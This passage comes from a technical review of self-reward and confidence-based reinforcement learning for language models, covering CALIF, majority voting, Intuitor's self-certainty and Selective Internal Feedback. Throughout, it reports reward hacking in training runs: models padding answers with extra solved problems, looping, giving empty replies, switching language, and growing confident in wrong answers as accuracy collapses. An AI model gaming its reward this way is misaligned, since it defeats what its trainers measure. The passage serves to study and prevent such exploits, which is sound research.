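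*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested training without the division. Removing it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 57.0% to 61.2% and made the outputs slightly more varied when the rewards came from a learned reward model, whose scores are noisy and often close together. It made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

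Another option is to set a minimum for the standard deviation, as *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) does for an efficiency bonus. A minimum of 0.3 would reduce the loop's advantage in the group of eight passing replies from 2.5 to 0.08. With a likelihood bonus, this should slow inflation, but the loop would still have the highest reward.

Amplification isn't always harmful. Gwak and Ritter added a bonus of at most 0.05 for more confident reasoning, and average accuracy on four benchmarks was about two points higher than without it. Training lasted only two passes over 30 problems.

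### Paying only inside a band

Yoon and colleagues' repair, called CALIF, stops paying for ever higher likelihood. Before training, the frozen model writes one reply to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. It then scores both replies given the request alone. The first score becomes the lower bound of a band and the second the upper bound. During training, the reward depends on where a new reply falls:

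- Below the band, the reply earns the ordinary constraint reward, v.
- Inside the band, it earns v plus a fixed bonus of 0.1, provided it satisfies at least one constraint.
- Above the band, it earns nothing, even if it satisfies every constraint.

If the lower bound is above the upper bound, there is no bonus. Replies that score no higher than the unconstrained reply receive v, and those that score higher receive nothing.

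The lower bound represents how well the model handled the constrained request before training, and the upper bound represents its natural answer. Within these bounds, a reply earns no extra reward for being more predictable. Each prompt has its own bounds, which avoids the problem a single cutoff caused in selective sampling.

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens per reply |
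|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full band | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| No lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| No upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

With the full band, Qwen3-1.7B satisfied more constraints than before training and kept its original quality. Removing the lower bound brought back the short, empty replies, because they now earned the bonus too. Removing the upper bound made replies longer and lowered their quality, but did much less damage than the direct bonus. One likely reason is that the bonus stayed fixed above the lower bound, so a reply gained nothing by becoming even more predictable.

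The upper bound is rough because it comes from a single random reply. If a constraint barely affects how the model answers, a new reply has about an even chance of landing above the bound, so a good reply can get no reward. This may be one reason constraint satisfaction rose less than with the checks alone. But the exact bounds don't seem to matter much, since Yoon and colleagues got similar results when they estimated them from eight replies of each kind and when they tried a narrower and a wider band.

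Across five set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality almost unchanged (4.51 before, 4.59 after). Training on the checks alone raised satisfaction to 44.9% but lowered quality to 2.96. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for training on the checks alone.

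A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. With the checks alone, raising β from 0.001 to 0.05 kept Qwen3-1.7B's quality at 3.98 but increased constraint satisfaction only from 22.22% before training to 23.00%. The penalty applies to any change in how the model answers the constrained prompt, including the changes needed to satisfy the constraint. CALIF still worked without a KL penalty. Yoon and colleagues did not combine a stronger penalty with the direct bonus, so these runs do not show whether it would have stopped the loops.

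They also tried giving the bonus to replies that a larger language model, acting as a judge, rated highly. For an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, this produced higher quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.9% against 29.8%). The quality comparison gives the judge's bonus an advantage, because the training judge and the final evaluation used the same rating instructions. CALIF needs no judge, but it assumes that the starting model already answers requests well.

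The evidence comes from small models, and Yoon and colleagues report the direct bonus and the missing-bound tests only for the smallest. Their quality ratings also come from language models, not people. The collapse under the direct bonus appears in the length and repetition counts as well as in those ratings.

Like the typicality test for images, the band depends on one number per output, so a stronger optimiser might still exploit it. For example, if half the tokens are gibberish at −3 each and half belong to a loop at −0.05 each, the average is about −1.5, close to an ordinary reply's. There was little sign of this in the Qwen3-1.7B run, where the share of unique two-token sequences was 0.698, almost the same as before training.

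Another possible repair is to combine likelihood with a measure of variety. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) scores texts by squaring the share of distinct two-word sequences and dividing the result by the logarithm of perplexity, which is −ℓ. Yoon and colleagues' averages give a score of roughly 0.34 for the model before training and 0.05 after training with the direct bonus, so the measure ranks the two correctly. As a reward, though, it would still be exploitable, because a long list of consecutive numbers is varied and almost perfectly predictable, so its score could be enormous.

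*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* describes a training run on mathematics problems that rewarded variety by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer to the same problem. The policy often raised this share by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was, and its average accuracy was slightly lower than with the correctness reward alone.

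## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

A policy rewarded for its own confidence can raise its reward just by becoming more certain of the text it already writes. Researchers accept this risk because the method doesn't require known correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics needs a trusted answer to every problem, and these are expensive to write and harder to obtain as models approach expert level. With a confidence reward, a model can train on any unlabelled problem by learning from the attempts it is most confident in.

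Rewarding confidence works only if confident answers tend to be right, as they often are at the start of training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, found that Phi-3.5-Mini assigned noticeably higher probability to its correct solutions to competition mathematics problems than to its incorrect ones.

### The formulas

He and colleagues compared five rewards. In the table, T is the number of tokens in a solution y, p_t is the model's next-token distribution at position t, H is entropy and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

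| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … · p_T(y_T) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) · Σ log p_t(y_t) |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) · Σ H(p_t) |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) · Σ KL(U‖p_t) |
| Majority voting | 1 if y ends in the most common answer among several samples, otherwise 0 |

He and colleagues call average log-probability "trajectory-level entropy". The name can mislead, because average log-probability scores a single text and entropy is a property of a whole distribution. The measure is closely related to the token entropy reward, since at any position the average of log p_t over the tokens that the model might draw is exactly −H(p_t). Unlike token entropy, average log-probability depends on which token the model drew.

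Self-certainty, the reward behind a method called Intuitor, behaves less like the other two. For a vocabulary of V tokens,

KL(U‖p_t) = −log V − (1/V) · Σ log p_t(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every token counts equally, so the score depends largely on how firmly the model rules out the tokens it doesn't want. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. A model that gives one token 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.1. A model that divides nearly everything evenly between two tokens and gives the other two a millionth each has an entropy of 0.69 and a self-certainty of 5.9. Self-certainty can therefore prefer a coin flip to a nearly certain choice.

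Majority voting is useful for contrast because it ignores token probabilities and compares only final answers.

### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove a theorem about majority voting on a single problem. Let P be the total probability of all solutions that end in the majority answer. If training kept the votes fixed and fully optimised the reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy, P would rise to

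P* = P · e^(1/β) / (P · e^(1/β) + 1 − P)

The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If the model gives that answer 40% of the time and β = 1, then P* = 1.087/1.687, or 64%. Repeating the update raises this to 83%, then 93%, and the fifth update brings it to 99%. A real training step covers only part of the distance to P*. A step that covers a tenth of it moves P from 40% to 42.4%.

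The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises P. It concludes that P converges geometrically to 1, and that the policy approaches

q(y) = p(y) / P₀ if y ends in the majority answer, and 0 otherwise

where p is the original model and P₀ is the initial value of P. The policy keeps its various routes to the majority answer, in their original proportions, and drops everything else. The result is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

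The proof assumes that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to P*, an assumption the theorem does not state. Without it, P could keep rising but level off below 1. The stated rate, at which 1 − P shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update, holds only if every update reaches P*. With β = 1, each update then cuts 1 − P by 63% as P approaches 1, compared with 6% if each update covers a tenth of the distance. The theorem's KL penalty is also measured from the latest policy, which changes during training. A penalty measured from the original model would hold P at 64% in the example.

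In a test on four problems with 1,024 samples per vote, P started between 7% and 15% and was above 98% after 50 steps. The majority answer never changed. The main experiments used only eight samples per vote, so chance could change the majority more easily.

To cover the other rewards, He and colleagues rewrite each one in terms of the cross-entropy between the model's distribution and an anchor distribution:

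H(anchor, p) = −Σ anchor(v) · log p(v)

For sequence probability and average log-probability, the anchor puts all its weight on the token the model wrote. For token entropy, the anchor is the model's own distribution. These three rewards increase as the cross-entropy falls. Self-certainty uses a uniform anchor and increases as the cross-entropy rises.

Their argument for rewards of the falling kind is a proof sketch. More probable outputs receive higher rewards, so training makes them even more probable and their advantage persists. The sketch excludes self-certainty because an improbable text can also have sharply peaked distributions. It also has a gap for averaged rewards, since an average can favour a less probable text, such as a long, repetitive one.

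### What self-reward can add

Huang and colleagues study a simpler case in which the reward is the log-probability under the frozen starting model. They accept that this training can't create information the model lacks. It can still help, because finding a model's most probable answer is hard while scoring a given answer is easy. Training can carry out the search once and store the result in the model.

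They count a model as sharpened if, for nearly all prompts, it gives most of its probability to y*, the starting model's most probable answer. A probability above one half is enough for greedy search to always find y*, because each token of y* then also has a probability above one half given the tokens before it.

The cost of reaching that point depends on a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts x of 1/p(y* | x)

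If the most probable answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the model must generate about a thousand answers to produce it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only draw and score samples needs at least on the order of C/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the model class. Here ε is the share of prompts on which the method may fail. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many samples comes close to this bound.

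A few hard prompts can dominate C. If y* has a probability of 50% on half the prompts and one in a million on the rest, C is about 500,000. Self-reward is therefore most efficient for making a model more consistent at something it already does fairly often. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid the bound under further assumptions about the models.

These results concern how hard it is to reach the most probable answer, not how good that answer is. For language models, the framework gives all answers the same length, which rules out the empty strings that exact search finds. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that the gain in true reward depends on the covariance between true reward and log-probability under the sharpened distribution. When answers are either right or wrong, this gives the same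 condition as for power sampling, that correct answers must be more probable on average than incorrect ones.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO with eight solutions per problem and no KL penalty, and tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the easier AMC 2023.

At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers. The voting reward then kept rising while accuracy on all three tests fell. The majority answers were also correct less and less often.

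Tuning postponed the collapse but rarely prevented it. Larger votes brought it on sooner. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. He and colleagues explain that a larger vote also strengthens the push towards the majority. Splitting each batch into single-problem updates caused a collapse within 20 steps, because the votes came from an earlier version of the policy. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps, which is unsurprising, since e^(1/β) is then about 10⁸⁷. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed near 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

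*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong majority votes as the main cause. When the researchers removed problems with incorrect majority answers from the training signal, performance stayed stable. Without this filter, the share of correct votes fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. The filter requires the true answers, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a label-free remedy.

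In an extreme version of the training, He and colleagues collected votes on 1,024 problems once and then made 1,024 updates without refreshing the votes. The voting reward reached its maximum of 1, and accuracy on all three tests fell to zero. The convergence theorem treats each problem in isolation, so it doesn't imply zero accuracy on new problems.

### How each reward fails

The formulas failed in different ways. Sequence probability produced very short solutions, since every extra token lowers the product. Average log-probability and token entropy produced repetition, because predictable tokens raise the average. Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. Voting does not directly reward short or repetitive wording, which may partly explain its stability.

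In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek's R1 and trained it on 6,753 programming problems.

| Reward | Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Code, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Very short solutions | Not tested |
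| Average log-probability | Repetition | Much shorter solutions |
| Token entropy | Repetition | Much shorter solutions |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline | Much shorter solutions, largest loss of accuracy |
| Majority voting | Slow decline | Not tested |

On code, every confidence reward cut the average solution from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100. Training on real test cases left the average at about 5,300. Accuracy with the token entropy reward peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% for the test-based training at step 100. With the self-certainty reward, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200.

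The starting models may account for much of the difference. A policy can raise its average confidence by adding predictable tokens or by removing uncertain ones. The code model's chains of thought were close to the 8,192-token limit at the start, so it had little room to add tokens but could remove many. Its use of words associated with reasoning fell by more than half. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also lists the loss of transition words among the effects of minimising entropy.

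The slow decline seen with self-certainty does not appear to be general either. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed completely when trained on science questions with self-certainty as the reward. On mathematics problems, a version of the model specialised in mathematics remained stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty.

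The code experiments showed likelihood inflation directly. Confidence rose for both correct and incorrect programs and became less useful for telling them apart. Jin and colleagues then tried to repair the self-certainty models with 40 steps of training on real test cases. A model first trained on self-certainty for 50 steps reached 15.1%, about the same as a model trained on tests from the start, but one trained on self-certainty for 105 steps reached only 12.0%.

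Asking a model to check its answers worked better than rewarding its confidence in them in a study by He and colleagues. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a proposed expression is much easier than finding one. Around step 200, the policy began to produce wrong answers that passed its own checks, but the checks later became more accurate again and stabilised above 50% accuracy. The share of correct solutions kept rising, and ended well above that of a model rewarded for average log-probability.

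### Training on one problem at a time

To see how the reward affects individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. Each run made 100 passes over one problem and sampled eight solutions per pass. They tracked whether the model's greedy answer was correct.

Training changed whether that answer was correct in three of the 25 cases, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more certain of its initial preference.

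The outcome depended largely on whether the highest-scoring sample was usually correct. If a model's greedy answer is wrong at first but its highest-scoring samples are right, training moves the model towards the right answer. In the problem that got worse, the highest-scoring sample kept switching between right and wrong.

A mistake on one problem did not always harm performance on others. The researchers chose six problems whose highest-scoring solutions were mostly wrong and trained a separate model on each. All six models learned to solve two other problems that the original model had got wrong. However, the same two problems had gone from wrong to right in the earlier test, so the original model was already close to solving them. This shows that sharpening can carry over between problems, but it is weak evidence of a general benefit.

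### Why small training sets resist collapse

He and colleagues next varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The stability at 32 problems and the collapse at 512 both held in three repetitions with different random seeds. Every run made 600 updates with 32 problems each, or 19,200 in total, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. With the smallest set, the model saw each problem 600 times.

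Training on the small sets also changed the model less. After 600 updates on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. He et al. suggest that the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. Training was also stable in a run on 32 problems selected to have mostly wrong majority answers, and accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

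Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation based on changes that affect every problem at once. For example, a language model might develop a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. Ding's simplified model has N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ sets the strength of the common part. If the policy answers + with probability p and takes votes among three samples, training pushes z_i on average by

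F = p · (1 − p) · (2p − 1)

This push is zero at p = 0.5 and otherwise strengthens the current preference. Over many updates, z_i changes at a rate proportional to

F(z_i)/N + λ² · (average of F over all problems)

The first term shrinks as N grows because each problem comes up less often in a larger training set, but the second term does not shrink because every update affects the common part.

The average push is zero when the model favours + on half the problems and − on the other half, all equally strongly. If these preferences start at 62% and random noise nudges them all slightly towards +, they become about 65% for + and 59% for −. The pushes are then 0.068 towards + and 0.043 towards −, so the imbalance grows. If the preferences start at 90%, a similar nudge gives about 92% and 88%, with pushes of 0.064 and 0.080, so the imbalance shrinks. The imbalance grows for starting preferences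 below about 79% and shrinks for those above.

Training is therefore a race. Each problem becomes confident enough to resist the common push after a time proportional to N, while the common push grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. In a large training set, it has time to overturn individual preferences. The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c = log(1/δ) / (λ² · log(F_max/F_start))

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, F_start is the push at the starting confidence and F_max is the largest possible push, 0.096. In simulations that started at 62% with λ = 0.1, the critical number was about 536. Below it, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Above it, the policy gave the same answer to every problem and accuracy fell to 50%, although the voting reward approached 1. Doubling λ should reduce the critical number to about a quarter.

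The value of 536 depends on the chosen λ, so its closeness to the threshold that He and colleagues observed is not confirmation. Ding did test the mechanism in a small Transformer that compared the sums of two groups of three digits. Collapse was more common with more problems and with a less confident starting model. A version without the common direction never collapsed, and adding that direction back brought the collapse back.

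Predicting collapse in advance was harder. The best prediction from the network's initial state was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and it usually underestimated the risk. Rewarding an even balance of + and − answers stopped the network from giving the same answer to every input, but the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory is only a plausible explanation for He and colleagues' results.

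### Where the method is useful

The results for small sets favour test-time training, in which a model trains on the problems it has to solve, without seeing the answers. He et al. tried this with majority voting on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Accuracy on those problems rose and then levelled off. It also rose on AIME 2024, which was not used in training.

This training can do more than make the original majority answers more frequent. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a majority vote among 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time. After 100 passes of test-time training, single samples were right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. If every problem had kept its initial majority answer, as the convergence theorem assumes, accuracy would have ended near that of the original vote. The larger model gained the equivalent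 of about five problems over that vote, so training probably corrected some of its majority answers.

Test-time training was less reliable for code and confidence rewards. Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of a programming test. Solutions became much shorter around step 70, later than in ordinary training. Accuracy fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty as the reward and stayed near 14% with token entropy. The problem set was larger than those on which training stayed stable in the mathematics experiments, but the task, model and rewards also differed.

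He and colleagues used the collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training on true answers. They trained seven models with majority voting and recorded the step at which agreement between the voting rewards and the true rewards fell below 1%. The later this "model collapse step" came, the more a model gained from ordinary training. The step predicted these gains better than the difference between a model's accuracy with one attempt and with 256. Measuring it for all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the ordinary training.

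However, three of the seven models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups. He and colleagues also describe the measure as label-free. The training uses no labels, but finding the stopping point as they define it requires the true answers.

A model that collapses late under one reward can still be unstable under another. The R1-trained Qwen model was among the most stable under majority voting on mathematics, with more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout training, but it collapsed under every confidence reward on code.

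## Whether updating the scorer prevents exploitation

A frozen scorer's weaknesses stay fixed, so a policy can keep searching for them throughout training. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that updating the scorer along with the policy protects a confidence reward from exploitation. Their method, Intuitor, trains a model with GRPO using self-certainty as the only reward.

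### The Intuitor experiment

In the main runs, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, the source of MATH500. Each step used 128 problems with seven solutions each, so one pass through the data took about 58 steps. The weight of the KL penalty is 0.005 in the paper's text but 0.0005 in its list of settings. For comparison, they also trained the same models with GRPO on the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, including on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

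| Model and test | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| 3B, LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

Training with self-certainty as the reward came close to training with correct answers on mathematics and did better on code, which neither run had trained on. The 1.5B model started low because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of its gain came from learning to respond properly.

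Zhao and colleagues then compared two scorers, the base model frozen before training and the current policy, using 224 responses per update. With the frozen scorer, the policy learned around the 100th update to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This happened after about 22,400 responses, less than half the number in a main run. As with the likelihood bonus from a frozen model, padding raised the score because the score was an average over tokens. The policy with the updated scorer did not learn to do this, and its training stayed stable.

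A similar behavior did appear with an updated scorer when Zhao and colleagues moved to a 7-billion-parameter model. Even before training, this model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. Training with the original settings made this worse, and performance broke down almost at once. They got training to work by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more solutions per problem.

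### Why a moving scorer can remove an exploit

GRPO reinforces responses that score above their group's average, so it reinforces a trick only if the trick scores higher than ordinary answers. Suppose the base model has a self-certainty of 20 on an ordinary solution and 24 on a solved problem of the same length. A response padded with the solved problem averages 22, so training reinforces it. If the scorer is frozen, these values never change, and the padded response always scores higher than the plain one.

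With an updated scorer, training might raise the policy's self-certainty on ordinary solutions to 25. If the appended text stays at 24, the padded response averages 24.5 and now scores below the unpadded one.

This explanation is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure these quantities. It also depends on when the policy starts appending problems. If it starts early in training, the updates can also increase its certainty about the appended text, and appending may continue to raise the reward. This could be what happened with the 7B model, which appended problems from the start.

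### Why certainty still pays

Updating the scorer adds no information about which answers are right. It also removes a limit on the reward, because the score of the same text can keep rising.

The mathematics is simplest for a single next-token distribution p over a vocabulary of V tokens. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts these scores into probabilities. The slope of self-certainty with respect to the raw score of token v is

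p(v) − 1/V

When four tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the slopes of self-certainty with respect to their logits are 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. Following these slopes raises the logits of the first two tokens and lowers those of the others, whichever token is correct. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this result in *No Free Lunch* to prove that maximising self-certainty lowers a policy's entropy.

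Their proof covers a policy that follows these gradients directly, but GRPO does not. It treats each score as a fixed number and does not reward a rise in certainty shared by the whole group. When Zhao and colleagues maximised self-certainty directly, accuracy rose and then collapsed, while GRPO remained stable. But entropy also fell steadily in the GRPO runs by Zhang and colleagues.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, construct an example in which GRPO fails as well. A model chooses among three answers with initial probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and only the second is correct. The model then writes one more token, and it is least certain of that token after the first answer and most certain after the third. Training therefore moves probability from the first answer to the other two, and eventually almost all of it to the third. The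 chance of a correct answer rises from 19% to about 52% and then falls towards zero, while average self-certainty keeps rising.

The scorer in this example changes continuously with the policy, but freezing it would make no difference, because all the responses share the same uncertainty about the first token, and this cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. This leaves only the certainty of the second token, which the example holds fixed. The example has no KL penalty, and Lu and colleagues do not claim that real models behave so simply.

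Updating the scorer is not enough by itself to prevent exploitation of other confidence rewards either. Zhao et al. trained the 1.5B model to minimise its own token entropy, again using the current policy as the scorer. After a few updates, the model wrote the same character for every prompt. He et al. suggest that self-certainty degrades more slowly because comparing each distribution with a uniform one is less aggressive than maximising probability directly.

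### Later tests

Later studies that trained on self-certainty with an updated scorer found early gains followed by a decline. The first three rows of the table show accuracy on mathematics, and the last shows accuracy on code.

| Study and model | Problems per step | Early accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 128 | 58.3% (step 20) | 45.4% (step 80) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 128 | 62.1% (step 20) | 53.2% (step 80) |
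| Lu and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 64 | 73.4% (step 30) | 0% (step 80) |
| Jin and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64 | 15.2% (about step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |

Zhang and colleagues came closest to repeating the Intuitor experiment. They trained the same 3B model on the same problems, with eight solutions per problem and a KL weight of 0.005. Its MATH500 score rose from 52.4% to 58.3%, then fell below its starting point. The score of an instruction-tuned version fell throughout training, from 63.6% to 49.6%. The score of a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics rose from 53.2% to 67.0% over 80 steps and was still improving.

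They also found that the early gain came mostly from better formatting. Before training, the 3B model gave 291 correct answers on MATH500, but 31 of them were not in the required format. After 20 steps it gave 289 correct answers, all but one properly formatted. After 40 steps it gave only 261 correct answers. (The paper's text lists 235, which is the number of wrong answers.) Some of Intuitor's gains on the same test may therefore also come from better formatting.

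The sharpest collapse was in the runs by Lu and colleagues, who trained on MATH with eight solutions per problem and the same KL weight. Accuracy fell to zero on both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct while average self-certainty rose, from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80 on Qwen and from 33.3 to 36.0 between steps 20 and 40 on Llama. The decline was smaller in the paper's comparison of ways to filter responses, where Intuitor peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%.

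In one example, a late Intuitor checkpoint was more certain of a wrong answer than an earlier checkpoint was of the correct one. The task was to list the proper divisors of 284, meaning those smaller than 284. The late checkpoint calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 off the list and repeatedly confirmed the incomplete list. Its self-certainty was 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the earlier checkpoint.

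In the code study where every confidence reward shortened the model's solutions, Jin and colleagues, working with two of Intuitor's creators, varied several settings to see whether they would prevent the collapse. The default run used 16 solutions per problem and no KL penalty, and ended at 9.3%. Runs with 12 and 8 solutions ended higher, at 14.2% and 14.6%, but they stopped after 70 and 80 steps, so the comparison is uneven. Still, self-certainty rose fastest with 16 solutions, and sampling more solutions did not prevent the collapse.

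A KL penalty of 0.005 slowed the decline. Accuracy was still 13.0% at step 80, but the average response had already shrunk to about 1,460 tokens. Updating the model three times on each batch sped up the decline, and accuracy was 9.2% by step 103. With a higher sampling temperature, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 15.8%, but still ended at 11.0%.

Qwen3-4B was an exception. After training with self-certainty as the reward, it solved 41.5% of the problems in one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% after training on real test cases, and the lead lasted through step 105. On a newer version of the benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same, at 26.3% and 26.5%.

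### What could explain the disagreement

Run length does not explain why the two experiments on Qwen2.5-3B differ, although a short run can end before the decline begins. Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy falling by step 40, while Intuitor's main run lasted 58 steps of the same size. Zhao and colleagues also trained the 3B model for two passes through the data, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

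Zhao and colleagues found that the 7B model's performance improved briefly and then declined at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, while training was stable at 1 × 10⁻⁶. Lu and colleagues used the higher rate and took twice as many steps per pass as the main Intuitor runs, which may have contributed to the collapse they saw. But Jin and colleagues used the lower rate and still saw a collapse on code.

The KL penalty does not seem to explain Intuitor's stability on mathematics. The 3B model's MATH500 score stayed between 59.8% and 61.8% with penalty weights from zero to 0.01. The penalty mattered more for code, where the LiveCodeBench score was 8.1% without it and 15.3% at a weight of 0.005.

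Doubling the solutions per problem from 7 to 14 raised Intuitor's MATH500 score from 61.2% to 64.4%. This need not contradict the faster rise in certainty on code, because more solutions give a more accurate estimate of which responses the model is most certain of. That helps as long as the more certain responses tend to be correct, but can hurt once they no longer do.

Intuitor's prompt for the 3B model included an instruction to stop immediately after the boxed answer, which discourages the model from adding another problem. Zhang and colleagues' prompt had no such instruction. Nobody appears to have tested this difference separately, although Zhao and colleagues expected the prompt to have a strong effect.

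Zhang and colleagues tested the role of the starting model by blending the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. Blends with up to 15% of the tuned model improved substantially, while a 20% blend and the fully tuned model improved little or not at all. They attribute this to the base model's higher initial entropy. Initial entropy helps predict which models will gain at first, but not how long the gains will last. The specialised mathematics model that kept improving for 80 steps in their study eventually declined in the longer runs by Lu and colleagues. Size does not reliably predict this either, since Qwen3-4B did well on code while a 7B coding model declined much like the 1.5B one.

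None of these later studies repeated the comparison between frozen and updated scorers under matched conditions. They show that updating the scorer does not reliably prevent likelihood inflation or a loss of accuracy, but updating may still be safer than freezing it.

### Selective Internal Feedback

Lu and colleagues keep the updated scorer but change how self-certainty becomes a reward. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), works as follows:

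1. It excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens.
2. It ranks the tokens in each remaining response by self-certainty and takes the average in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread from the most certain to the least certain.
3. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible responses to the same problem, and 0 otherwise. If all the rewards for a problem are equal, that problem does not contribute to the update.

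A few extremely certain passages can raise an overall average, but they cannot produce a favorable result in a comparison that covers the whole range. The table shows average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science tests after one pass through MATH. The Intuitor and GRPO figures come from the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy, while the SIF figures come from the end of training.

| Model | Before | Intuitor | SIF | GRPO with correct answers |
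|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

Two controls on Qwen3-1.7B suggest that the improvement does not come simply from using fewer responses or from all-or-nothing rewards. Randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of Intuitor's responses resulted in final MATH accuracy of 0%, 3.1% and 15.1%, respectively. With rewards for the two most certain of eight responses, accuracy peaked at 75.9% at step 20 but ended at 6.1%. Lu and colleagues ran each control only once.

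In a 40-step run of test-time training, removing both the windows and the minimum length lowered average accuracy only from 47.2% to 46.8%, but the run was probably too short to reveal a collapse. Without the windows and minimum length, a response has to beat three quarters of the others on average self-certainty. With eight responses and no ties, that means finishing in the top two, which is the same reward rule that collapsed in the 115-step control. In a separate comparison, the length limit alone was not enough to match SIF, which suggests that the windows contribute to its stability.

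SIF still rewards certainty, so appending a solved problem could in principle exploit it. If the added tokens are more certain than everything in the original solution, they shift every window except the lowest towards more certain tokens. The padded response then wins nine of the ten windows against the original, and it needs only eight.

The results so far cover only models of up to 3 billion parameters and runs of at most 115 steps. SIF held up much better than Intuitor in these runs, but on Qwen3-1.7B its average across the 12 tests still fell from 46.6% at the best checkpoint to 45.3% at the end.

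## Rewarding reasoning by the likelihood of a known answer

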